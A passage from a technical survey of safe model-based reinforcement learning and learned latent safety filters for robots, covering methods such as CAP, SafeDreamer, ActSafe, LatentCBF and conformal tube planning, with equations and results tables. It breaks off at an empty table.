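The formula needs a lot of data to give a small u. On a grid of 64 squares with four actions and δ = 1%, reducing u to 0.1 takes about 9,200 visits to every state-action pair, or 2.4 million visits in total. In Ma and colleagues' experiments on a grid of that size, the agent made 15,000. With so little data the penalty is large, and they acknowledge that a penalty that large can rule out every policy.

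In practice they use a rough measure of uncertainty for u, such as the spread of the networks' predictions, and adjust κ after every episode:

> κ ← max{0, κ + α (J − d)}

Here J is the cost of the episode, d is the limit and α is a small step size. The planner becomes more cautious after a high-cost episode and less cautious after a low-cost one.

On 100 randomly generated grids, this version, called CAP, never used a policy that exceeded the limit, and its reward was close to that of a planner that knew the true dynamics. With a fixed κ, the average cost over all grids was below the limit from the second episode on, but the number of policies over the limit kept rising because the same κ was too small for some grids and too large for others.

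The two harder tests used constrained CEM for planning. One required a simulated half-cheetah to limit its speed, and the other a car to race from image inputs without skidding. The table compares CAP with two model-free methods. Each episode has 1,000 steps.

| Task | Method | Reward | Final cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, limit 152 | CAP | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 of 100 |
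| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,437 | 151 | 108 of 1,000 |
| | FOCOPS | 1,591 | 160 | 203 of 1,000 |
| Car racing, limit 0 | CAP | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 of 200 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 of 1,000 |
| | FOCOPS | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 of 1,000 |

On the half-cheetah, CAP matched the reward of PPO-Lagrangian with a tenth of the data and exceeded the limit in a much smaller share of episodes. Its results were less encouraging in car racing, where its car skidded in nearly half of the episodes. PPO-Lagrangian's car skidded least often, but only because it hardly learned to drive.

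Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, examined how model error distorts the cost estimate when an agent changes its policy. The agent can measure the cost of its current policy in the real environment but has to predict the cost of the next one. Let e be the largest model error and q the largest change in the policy, both as differences in probability between 0 and 1. The prediction can be wrong by at most

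> 4D/(1−γ) × [ qe + γ(q² + 2qe)/(1−γ) ],

where D is the largest inconsistency between the cost values the agent predicts for successive states.

With D = 1, γ = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the bound is about 4 for a perfect model and 44 for a model with 5% error. A small model error can therefore outweigh everything else in the estimate, because it affects which states the agent expects to visit at every later step. If the policy doesn't change, q and the bound are both zero, however inaccurate the model is.

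Zanger and colleagues considered the bound too strict to enforce directly. Their algorithm replaces the largest errors with average ones and estimates the model's error from disagreement within an ensemble. It ends an imagined trajectory when the accumulated disagreement reaches a limit, and trains on more real data when the average disagreement is high. These changes make the safety guarantee approximate.

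They compared it with three model-free methods on simulated walking robots. The table gives the total cost, in thousands, that each method had accumulated by the time it produced a policy that met the limit and earned a set reward.

| Task | Model-based | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot between walls | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
| Half-cheetah behind a moving object | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
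| Four-legged robot on a circle | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 |

The totals are lower mainly because the model-based method learned from far fewer steps. During training, it stayed within its limit slightly less consistently than the others. It also did poorly in early tests on Safety-Gym, where the robots see only part of their surroundings.

A cost estimate can be wrong even when the model is exact. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, point out that most benchmarks limit the plain sum of costs over an episode, while standard methods estimate a discounted sum over an infinite future. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts less than 1% as much in the discounted sum as one at the start. In a simple test, the standard estimate of how a policy change would affect the total cost was wrong by more than 100%. Dai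 and colleagues instead calculate how each policy parameter affects the plain sum by differentiating through a simulator or a learned model. Their estimate is accurate only for small policy changes, since its error can grow with the square of the change.

### SafeDreamer

In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) applied constrained CEM to a world model that learns from camera images. They trained DreamerV3's world model to predict costs as well as rewards and observations. Two further networks estimate the reward and the cost still to come after an imagined trajectory ends.

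SafeDreamer has three versions. The first plans at every step. It draws some action sequences at random and others from a policy trained only for reward, then ranks them with constrained CEM. To compare an H-step plan with a limit d for the whole episode, it scales up the cost of the plan:

> (predicted cost over H steps / H) × episode length < d

With 1,000-step episodes and 15-step plans, one predicted collision scales up to an estimate of 67 for the episode (ignoring discounting), so a limit near zero rules the plan out. But the test doesn't cover anything after the plan's last step, so with a two-step plan the braking car could still coast at (4, 3).

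The second version accounts for later danger. Once enough plans meet the limit, it ranks them by

> estimated reward − λ × estimated cost,

where both estimates include what is still to come after the plan. The hard limit therefore covers only the planned steps, while a penalty covers the rest. The algorithm adjusts λ according to the cost of real episodes. The third version doesn't plan during operation. It trains a policy on imagined 15-step trajectories with an adjustable penalty, which makes decisions much faster.

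Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five image-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark similar to Safety-Gym, with five training runs each. After two million steps, the third version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method with a cost limit, and its cost was 94.3% lower. Low cost alone would be weak evidence of success, since the robots start in a safe place and could stay there. But on two of the tasks, SafeDreamer also matched the reward of DreamerV3, which ignores cost, while keeping cost close to zero.

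Planning worked better on a task with moving obstacles, where the first version earned more reward than the third. On a box-pushing task, only the third version reliably found the best technique, wedging the robot's head into a gap in the box. Huang and colleagues suggest that the planner's sequences were too few and too short for it to find this technique.

One baseline used constrained CEM with the true simulator as its model, so it made no prediction errors. It still had difficulty staying safe on the task with moving obstacles. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its limited horizon and the lack of any estimate of costs beyond it.

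### Exploring under a cost limit

SafeDreamer and the methods before it can exceed their limits while they learn. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves that an agent can keep expected cost within a limit in every episode and still learn a nearly optimal policy. Like the work of Prajapat and colleagues, it assumes smooth dynamics and plans with a set of plausible models.

ActSafe estimates cost pessimistically: a policy counts as safe if its expected cost is within the limit even under the worst plausible model. A policy that differs only slightly from a safe one also counts if the difference can't raise the cost above the limit. The agent needs at least one safe policy to start with.

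Learning then has two phases. In the first, the agent ignores its task and runs the safe policy that could pass through the most uncertain states, judged by whichever plausible model predicts the most uncertainty. Each run narrows the error bars, which lowers the worst-case cost of other policies and adds some of them to the safe set. In the second phase, the agent chooses the safe policy with the highest reward.

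An agent that pursued reward from the start could settle on a suboptimal policy. The best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and learning more about the policies that currently earn the most reward may never show that the best policy is safe.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the limit. After a finite number of episodes, the agent's reward is also within ε of the best that any policy in the reachable safe set can achieve. The bound on that number is very large and grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. Halving ε multiplies it by at least four.

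In their first tests of ActSafe, As and colleagues used Gaussian processes on a pendulum and a cart-pole. ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any cost, while a version that planned with the average model broke the limits. ActSafe's pessimism led to a lower final reward on the pendulum task than the less cautious methods achieved.

The version for camera images replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of world models and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. It keeps the two phases and the pessimism but loses the guarantee, because the true dynamics may lie outside the ensemble's predictions. It also starts without a safe policy. Each agent first collects data for 200,000 steps (200 episodes of 1,000 steps), during which violations don't count. As and colleagues justify this warm-up by comparing it to supervised practice in a controlled setting. A robot that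 could damage itself would need such a setting or a good simulator.

After the warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations on Safety-Gym than both LAMBDA and the third version of SafeDreamer, as well as a model-free method. Each method was trained ten times. ActSafe's reward was slightly below LAMBDA's. On harder tasks that gave no reward until the robot reached its goal, ActSafe did much better than an agent that pursued reward from the start, and it exceeded its cost limit only once.

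In these tests by As and colleagues, SafeDreamer generally did worse than LAMBDA in both safety and reward, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found. The two groups used different training procedures, and each ran the other's method as a baseline, so it is unclear which method is better.

### What an average allows

ActSafe's theorem limits the expected cost of an episode, as do the constraints in SafeDreamer, CAP and the method of Zanger and colleagues, but none of them limits the cost of any single episode. If each step of contact with an obstacle has a cost of 1, an agent can meet an average limit of 1 by having one step of contact in every episode, but also by having 999 episodes without contact and then one with 1,000 steps of contact. If costs are never negative and average at most d, the chance of an episode with cost m or more can be as high as d/m.

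The cost function may also not reflect how serious a violation is. If every contact costs 1, brushing against a cone counts as much as hitting a person. A designer can assign a higher cost to hitting a person, but a limit on average cost will still permit it if it is rare enough. With a limit of 1 and a cost of 10,000 for hitting a person, a policy that hits someone once in 10,000 episodes meets the limit.

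A limit of exactly zero would close this gap, because an average of zero allows no violations. But the learned agents have only come close to zero, and short tests can easily miss the remaining violations. Huang and colleagues evaluated each trained agent over ten episodes. A policy with a serious accident in 1% of its episodes would complete ten episodes without one about 90% of the time.

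## Safety value functions on images and world models (from 2025)

Penalties, cost limits and safety margins all require a definition of failure that a program can check. For collisions, a designer can use the distance to the nearest obstacle. A formula for how close a robot is to spilling an open bag of sweets is much harder to write, although anyone can see in a photograph whether the sweets are on the table. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) learns the safety value function V from such images, inside a world model. Its *latent safety filter* uses V to override a policy or a human operator before a failure becomes unavoidable.

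### Learning V from labelled images

They build and run the filter in four steps:

1. Record images and actions from good attempts, random movements and failures, and train a world model on them. Its encoder turns each observation into a latent state z.
2. Label the recorded images as safe or failed, and train a classifier l(z) that is positive for safe latent states and negative for failed ones. It takes the place of the safety margin.
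3. Start from the latent state of a recorded image and imagine a short trajectory with the world model. Use the discounted safety Bellman equation to learn V from many such trajectories, along with a safe policy that chooses the action with the highest V.
4. During operation, predict the latent state that the task policy's action would lead to. If V there is above a threshold ε, carry out the action. Otherwise, carry out the safe policy's action.

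The robot needs real failures only for the first step. LS3 also trained a classifier in a latent space, but that classifier scored how likely a state was to belong to a successful run. The safety value function V instead depends on whether any actions can avoid failure, so the robot can learn to recover without demonstrations of recovery.

In theory the threshold ε could be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.4 in one simulation and 0.3 on a real robot to allow for errors. A positive threshold also offsets some of the bias from discounting. Suppose the classifier gives 1 for every safe image and −1 for every failed one. A state that leads to failure in k steps, whatever the robot does, has a discounted value of 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.98, this value is negative only if the failure is at most 34 steps away, but it is below 0.4 for failures up to 59 steps away.

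When a world model's predictions are random, V averages over the possible next states. Ignoring the discount, a state whose best action still carries a 10% risk of unavoidable failure has a value of 0.8, well above either threshold. Nakamura and colleagues note that a designer could make the filter more cautious by using the worst of several sampled predictions instead of the average.

### Tests on a car, blocks and a bag of sweets

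The first test used a simulated car that drove at constant speed and had to steer around a circular obstacle. The system is small enough to compute the exact V on a grid. Working from images and the car's heading, the filter gave V the right sign in 97.6% of states, compared with 98.0% for a version that knew the car's true position. From 250 starting states where a crash was avoidable, the safe policy avoided the obstacle in 240, and the version with the true position avoided it in 246. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a crash.

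In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. The task policy already had a penalty for toppling. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with one that limits the estimated risk of a violation, running each 50 times.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
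| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk limit of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk limit of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter improved both safety and task success, because a run that topples a block also fails the task. The unfiltered policy toppled blocks in 18 runs and the filtered one in 10, so chance could explain part of the difference. In one unsafe sequence, V became negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

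The third test used a real robot arm, which had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,300 recorded trajectories, including 150 in which the arm spilled sweets. Nakamura and colleagues used the same filter for a human operator and for two policies learned from demonstrations. One policy had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those 4 attempts lost a single sweet. The other policy had learned a good grasp and spilled one sweet in 15 attempts, with or without the filter.

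The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which were stiffer and held sweets of different weights. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can prevent only failures that the world model can predict, and that it has no formal guarantee because of errors in the world model, the classifier and V.

### When a safe and an unsafe state look the same

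Many world-model encoders learn by predicting their own next latent state, and they can do this well while discarding parts of the image that matter for safety. If a safe state and an unsafe one are encoded as the same latent state, any filter that works from that latent state must treat them the same. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) showed that latent filters fail when the latent state lacks the relevant information.

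*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures the problem using recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe. The method groups similar latent states and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. To reject all the recorded unsafe actions, a filter that makes one decision per cell must reject every cell that contains one, so it also rejects at least that share of the safe actions.

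For example, suppose 100 recorded actions, 10 of them unsafe, fall evenly into ten cells. If each cell contains one unsafe action, the overlap is 100%. If all ten unsafe actions are in the same cell, the overlap is zero. The overlap depends on cell size, so it is useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution but doesn't limit filters that can make distinctions within a cell.

Mootz and colleagues used it to compare three ways of supplying the safety labels:

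- train a classifier on the latent state of a finished world model;
- add the labels to the training of the world model itself;
- train a separate encoder on the labels alone and leave the world model unchanged.

The test used a simulated maze in which a planner steers a ball to a goal. A block stands in a random place and is visible only in the camera images, while the ball's position and speed are also available directly. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes.

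All three filters used *conformal calibration*, which sets a threshold from n unsafe actions that the classifier wasn't trained on. The classifier gives each action a danger score, and the filter refuses any action that scores at or above the threshold. With n = 598 and a permitted error δ of 2%, the threshold is the 11th lowest score. If a new unsafe action comes from the same distribution as those n actions, the filter accepts it with probability at most δ. This holds even if the classifier is poor, but the filter then tends to refuse more safe actions.

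| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Runs ending in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| Classifier on the world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 4% |
| World model's own training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 7% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer contacts. The other two filters stopped the planner in most runs, which also gave it fewer chances to touch anything.

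All three filters accepted about 2% of unsafe actions overall, in line with their calibration. But the filter on the unchanged world model accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. Mootz and colleagues also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the unchanged world model never distinguished the two scenes, while the filter with the separate encoder did so in 86% of pairs. A filter can therefore have a low average error and still miss a danger that its encoder does not capture.

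The 2% limit applies to each unsafe proposal, so the risk over a whole run can be higher. Lowering the limit (δ) to 0.2% raised the share of safe actions refused from 16% to 28% with the separate encoder, and from 30% to 67% with the unchanged world model.

The calibration used random actions, so its guarantee doesn't strictly cover the actions a planner chooses. The comparison also used only one maze and one world model. The version trained with labels had only one run, with one label weight, and a larger weight might have worked better.

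### More sensors on a humanoid robot

A separate encoder can recover information that the world model's encoder discarded, but only if the camera captured it. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) tests whether a second sensor helps. The filter receives camera images, distance measurements from a laser scanner (LiDAR), or both. It can override the walking speed and direction of a Unitree G1 humanoid, while another controller moves the joints. V measures how far the robot can stay outside a one-metre zone around an obstacle. Three of the six versions of the filter also use a world model to predict the next latent state before evaluating V.

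In simulation, the robot had to cross a room with up to two bins in its way. On the real robot, Li used ten layouts with one bin, each arranged so that the robot would hit the bin without a filter. The hardware results below come from filters that Li had retrained on 157 recorded walks by the real robot.

| Filter input | Success, simulation | Collisions, simulation | Success, real robot | Collisions, real robot |
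|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55% | 49% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Camera | 72% | 30% | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Camera, world model | 74% | 27% | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| LiDAR | 79% | 20% | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| LiDAR, world model | 75% | 23% | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Both sensors | 79% | 18% | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Both, world model | 82% | 19% | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

LiDAR made more difference than the world model. The camera filter's performance also dropped the most in the move to hardware. Before retraining, it succeeded in 2 of 10 trials and collided in 8, while the filter with both sensors succeeded in 6 and collided in 2.

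Ten trials are too few to show that two sensors are better than LiDAR alone. They also say little about what the filter costs, because the unfiltered robot failed every time. In simulation, the filter with both sensors and no world model didn't slow the robot, whose average speed was 0.42 m/s compared with 0.40 m/s unfiltered. (The simulated success and collision rates without a filter add up to 104%, although by Li's definitions no run can count as both, so small differences in these figures deserve caution.)

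### When the world model predicts wrongly

V can be wrong even if the latent state contains everything relevant. A world model trained only on dry roads will predict that a car on ice stops in time, and V will be positive in states from which the real car is certain to crash.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) makes the filter stricter when V overestimates safety. Its method, ACoFi, records the estimated safety Q of the chosen action. After the action, it calculates an updated estimate R from the new observation and stores the shortfall max(Q − R, 0). It then adds a high quantile q of past shortfalls to the threshold for the next action.

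*Adaptive conformal inference* chooses the quantile. The designer sets a target α for how often a shortfall may exceed q. ACoFi keeps a working value α(t), uses the 1 − α(t) quantile, and updates it by

> α(t+1) = α(t) + λ(α − err),

where err is 1 if the latest shortfall exceeded q and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each excess lowers α(t) by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and each step without one raises it by 0.01. The changes balance when one step in five has an excess.

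This works for any sequence of data and doesn't assume that new cases resemble old ones. With these settings and α(t) starting at 0.2, the share of excesses over T steps differs from α by at most 17/T. That limit is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 34 points after 50, so the guarantee is weak for short runs. In the long run, the task policy's action can lead to a learned V below the threshold on at most a share α of steps. The guarantee doesn't cover real collisions, because the learned V may be wrong.

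Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car that had to use camera images to reach goals among obstacles. The table shows averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Steps with an unsafe learned value | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.4 | 44 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 0.80 |

Compared with a fixed threshold, ACoFi greatly reduced unsafe steps and had a modest effect on the number of goals reached. But with any filter in the table, the car reached fewer than a quarter as many goals as it did without one. In an easier driving test with random changes to speed and steering, ACoFi cut unsafe steps from 3.4 to 2.4 out of about 600, and the car still reached every goal.

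Cao and Bansal (2026) point out in *When World Models Lie* that Q and R come from the same learned function, so they can agree when both are wrong. In their simulation, a car entered a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. ACoFi's shortfall stayed at zero for several steps, and the car crashed. UNISafe, a filter that treats a state as unsafe when several networks disagree about it, also failed because its networks agreed on the wrong prediction.

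Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between each predicted latent state and the encoding of the camera image that follows. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent distances into a radius. The filter searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest V it finds. When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes. A cap on the radius, set from recorded trajectories, makes the search less likely to reach latent states that match no real situation.

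Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for their simulated arm, the limit is 30% of steps plus 17/T, and it holds with probability at least 95% if the new run resembles the calibration runs. For a run of 100 steps, the limit is therefore 47%. Cao and Bansal say the method has no formal safety guarantee. Even when the true latent state is within the radius, the filter evaluates it with a V learned from the same flawed model. The error measure also doesn't capture anything the encoder discards, such as the block in the maze.

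The simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With the world model's ordinary errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. They then delayed the images or changed the model's time step. Their filter had the highest success rate under these conditions, although more runs ended unfinished because the task policy hadn't learned to resume after an intervention. UNISafe had fewer failures but often stalled the robot.

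On a real arm, they replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, using 20 successes and 20 failures in each of three conditions. With images delayed by ten steps, the best rival filter prevented half as many failures as theirs. Each decision took 40 milliseconds instead of about 18, which still fit within the robot's 67-millisecond step. Replays can't show how a filter affects a policy that reacts to its corrections, so the simulation is better evidence of how much the filter hurts task performance.

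### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

The filters described so far switch to the safe policy at the last moment, when an action looks dangerous. The safest action often works against the task. On the bag-lifting task, such a filter prevented a spill but also stopped the policy from lifting the bag.

A filter can instead look for the smallest correction that keeps safety from falling too quickly. Write Q(z, a) for the safety value after action a. For a proposed action a′, the filter searches for the action a that will

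> minimise ‖a − a′‖
>
> subject to Q(z, a) − ε ≥ β (V(z) − ε).

This is the control barrier condition with a small buffer ε, and β corresponds to the earlier 1 − η. The limit tightens gradually as V falls, so the filter can start with small corrections while many safe actions are still available.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* why existing latent filters couldn't do this. A classifier outputs nearly the same value for every safe state, so V also stays almost constant until a failure is close. In the braking car example, accelerating at (1, 2) would lower the true V from 6 to 1, which a condition with β = 0.5 forbids. But if the margin is 1 for every permitted position and −1 otherwise, V is 1 both before and after accelerating, so the filter doesn't intervene until the next action would make a crash unavoidable.

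Their method, LatentCBF, penalises steep slopes in the classifier during training, which produces a graded margin from the same safe and failed labels. They prove that V's steepest slope is at most a fixed multiple of the margin's, provided that γL < 1, where L is the largest factor by which a step can stretch the distance between two states. With γ = 0.98, a step may stretch distances by only about 2%. The theorem shows that a smooth margin is enough for a smooth V, but their evidence that a steep margin spoils V comes from a numerical example with a car.

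A second problem is that the safe policy supplies all the data for learning Q. That policy may never grasp the bag, so Q is unreliable for the actions the task requires. LatentCBF adds the task policy's actions to the data. In simulation, its interventions were 45% smoother than those of a switching filter, and on a real arm, the share of attempts that completed the task safely rose from 38% to 80%.

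Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, use a simpler search. They sample actions from the safe policy and from around the proposed action, then choose the sample closest to the proposed action among those with a high enough Q. This worked better overall than taking the first action sampled from the safe policy. Their filter also takes the safety rule as a written instruction, so one V can serve several rules. The filter transferred partially to rules it hadn't seen in training.

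The largest hardware test of smooth correction comes from a robot hand. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a 16-joint hand to move an object into a series of positions without dropping it. Their main filter uses neither a world model nor V. It learns in a simulator to add a correction δ to the task policy's action, and until the object falls it earns at every step

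> 1 / (1 + w‖δ‖²/16).

An uncorrected step receives the full reward of 1, and a larger w penalizes corrections more heavily. The designer can change w during operation without retraining. The filter learns how much correction a particular task policy needs.

In simulations with a rubber duck, Chuang and colleagues compared it with two filters that use a learned V. They counted a goal as reached if the object came within 2 cm and 0.4 radians of the target.

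| Filter (simulation) | Goals reached | Goals with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Switch to the safe policy | 79.3% | 8.2% |
| Nearest action under the barrier condition | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Learned correction, w = 0.5 | 91.3% | 4.5% |

The abrupt switch lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points and prevented few drops. The barrier condition nearly halved the drops but still lowered the success rate by 10 points, whereas the learned correction lowered it by less than one point.

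The experiments on the real hand used four objects and six wrist orientations, with 1,200 goals for each row below. One task policy received the object's position from a motion-capture system, and the other received only images from a depth camera on the wrist.

| Real hand | Within 2 cm | Within 1 cm | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture, no filter | 95.2% | 75.6% | 16 |
| Motion capture, filter | 91.5% | 67.2% | 4 |
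| Depth camera, no filter | 71.8% | 38.3% | 88 |
| Depth camera, filter | 66.7% | 31.8% | 46 |

The filter hurt performance more on precise goals, which also required an angle within 0.2 radians, than on loose ones. With the depth camera, it reduced wineglass drops only from 51 to 40, and those 40 were most of the 46 drops that remained. On the wineglass task, the unfiltered camera policy reached 50% of its goals, compared with 84% in simulation.

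## Robust and constrained planning in world models (from 2026)

A safety filter corrects one action at a time, while a constrained planner such as SafeMPC can choose a different route. But SafeMPC works with a few known state variables, whereas a world model's latent variables have no clear physical meaning, and nobody knows in advance how wrong its predictions can be.

Two methods from 2026 plan under constraints in latent space. One measures the world model's errors and leaves a margin around the plan to allow for them, while the other makes every step of the plan satisfy a learned barrier condition. Both use the model's gradients as well as samples.

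### Samples and gradients

CEM gets information about a constraint only by testing complete action sequences. The constraint can lower a sequence's rank or remove it, but it doesn't show how to make an unsafe sequence safe. Younger adds that failing to find a permitted sequence doesn't show whether none exists or too few were sampled. If one sequence in 1,000 is permitted, a batch of 300 contains none 74% of the time. If one in 100,000 is permitted, even a batch of 65,536 contains none 52% of the time.

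A neural network also provides gradients, which show how a small change in each action would alter the predicted cost and constraint. Suppose the braking car is at (4, 3), its plan is to coast for two steps, and its actions can take any value from −1 to 1. The plan ends at (10, 3), from which full braking would stop the car at 16. The gradient shows that each unit of braking moves this stopping point back by about 4.5 in the first step and 3.5 in the second, which immediately gives the planner a direction for changing the plan.

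Gradients help planning only if the model is smooth and accurate enough for them to be reliable. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) compared gradient-based planning and CEM without constraints, using the same world model of Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm. The gradient planner succeeded in 83.5% of runs and CEM in 57%, but the gradient planner took 0.43 seconds per step and CEM took 0.07. When they trained the model on single-step predictions instead of five-step sequences, the gradient planner's success rate fell to 24.5%.

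Planners can also use methods other than CEM and gradients. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) grows a tree of reachable latent states. On a real robot, this tree search solved 29 of 30 problems, while CEM and *model predictive path integral control* (MPPI), which samples action sequences and averages them with more weight on the better ones, each solved 23. In *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026) replaced search with a network trained to choose the next action from the current and goal images. It matched or beat CEM in seven of eight comparisons, with at least 100 times less computation per decision. But a network that outputs an action without predicting its results produces no plan to constrain.

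### From held-out errors to an error bound

Nath and colleagues call their constrained planner SLS². Its encoder turns each camera image into 5 numbers for Reacher and 12 for tasks that involve moving a cube or a rope. The latent state also includes the change in these numbers since the previous image, which gives information about speed. A small network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action.

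To measure this network's errors, they compare its predictions with n recorded transitions. If e is the difference between the actual and predicted latent state, the score of a transition is

> r = eᵀ Σ(s, a)⁻¹ e,

where Σ describes the usual size and direction of the errors. *Conformal prediction* sorts the n scores and takes the one in position

> (n + 1)(1 − δ/H), rounded up,

as the bound q. Suppose a new transition is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that their joint distribution would be the same in any order. Its score then exceeds q with probability at most δ/H, and the chance that this happens at any of H steps is at most δ.

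For example, with 999 transitions, ten steps and δ = 10%, q is the 990th lowest score. With one latent variable, a typical error of 0.1 and q = 9, the error bound is 0.3. Unlike the Gaussian-process bounds, this one doesn't require knowing how smooth the true dynamics are. It also needs little data. This example requires at least 99 transitions, and Nath and colleagues used 40,000 or more for each task.

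They set the safety constraint similarly. A classifier c, trained on simulator images labelled safe or violating, gives safer latent states higher scores. They calibrate a threshold η on held-out violating images so that a new violating image, exchangeable with those, scores above η with probability at most δ. Mootz and colleagues did the same with unsafe actions. The planner must also stay inside an ellipsoid that contains about 90% of the calibration states, which keeps it from planning through unfamiliar states.

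### A tube around the plan

SLS² surrounds the planned states with a *tube*, a series of regions that contain every latent state the errors could produce. SafeMPC's growing ellipsoids serve the same purpose, but its designer fixes the strength of the feedback corrections beforehand. SLS² uses *system level synthesis* to optimise the corrections together with the plan, through matrices Φ(k, j) that describe how much of an error at step j remains at step k. Once the planner has approximated the dynamics by linear functions around a path, the equations for these matrices are also linear, so the matrices are much easier to optimise than the corrections themselves.

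The planner then searches for a plan and corrections that

> minimise the task cost plus a penalty on the size of the tube
>
> subject to s(k+1) = f(s(k), a(k)) for k = 0, …, H−1 and, for k = 0, …, H, c(s(k)) ≥ η + τ(k) and the tube lies inside the ellipsoid of familiar states.

The margin τ(k) is the most that earlier errors could lower the classifier's score:

> τ(k) = ‖∇c(s(k)) Φ(k, 0)‖ + … + ‖∇c(s(k)) Φ(k, k−1)‖

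Suppose each step adds an error of up to 0.3 and the corrections halve the error left from earlier steps. After three steps the tube extends 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.525 to either side of the plan. If the score changes by 2 for each unit of distance, the planned state must score at least 1.05 above η. The corrected actions must also stay within the robot's limits, so the planner tightens those limits in the same way.

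### What the probability covers

Nath and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the latent states and actions stay inside the tube for all H steps of a plan. The theorem assumes the following:

- The error score at each step is exchangeable with the calibration scores.
- The error bounds at the planned states are at least as wide as those at the states the robot actually reaches. This holds automatically on the cube and rope tasks, where Σ is the same everywhere.
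- The corrections keep the system inside the tube when linear functions stand in for the network around the plan.

The theorem concerns latent states, so ruling out a collision also requires the classifier to recognise any violation inside the tube. The classifier's threshold limits the probability of missing a single violating image, but the theorem doesn't combine that probability with δ.

The guarantee also covers only one plan, but an MPC robot plans again after every action. In the example above, each step has a 1% chance of an error outside its bound, so the chance of at least one such error over 40 steps can be as high as 40%. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026), which developed the method for systems with known state variables, likewise gives a weaker probabilistic guarantee for repeated planning than for a single plan.

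The planning problem also has no terminal constraint. It includes a cost on the last state but doesn't require that state to lie in a control invariant set, and there is no backup policy. A short plan could therefore still lead the braking car to (7, 3), where a crash is unavoidable.

The experiments used an error level of 0.1 for Reacher and the cube but 0.4 for the rope. If 0.4 applies to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance of staying in the tube. If it applies to each step, the theorem guarantees nothing over the ten steps of a rope plan.

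### Tests with and without tubes

The Reacher arm had to avoid a range of angles at its second joint. On the cube task, a robot had to carry a cube to a target without raising its gripper above 9 cm, and on the rope task, two arms had to move a rope over a bump. Nath and colleagues used about 35 start and goal combinations per task. In the table, "both" means a run was safe and reached its goal.

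| Planner | Reacher, safe | Reacher, both | Cube, safe | Cube, both | Rope, safe | Rope, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
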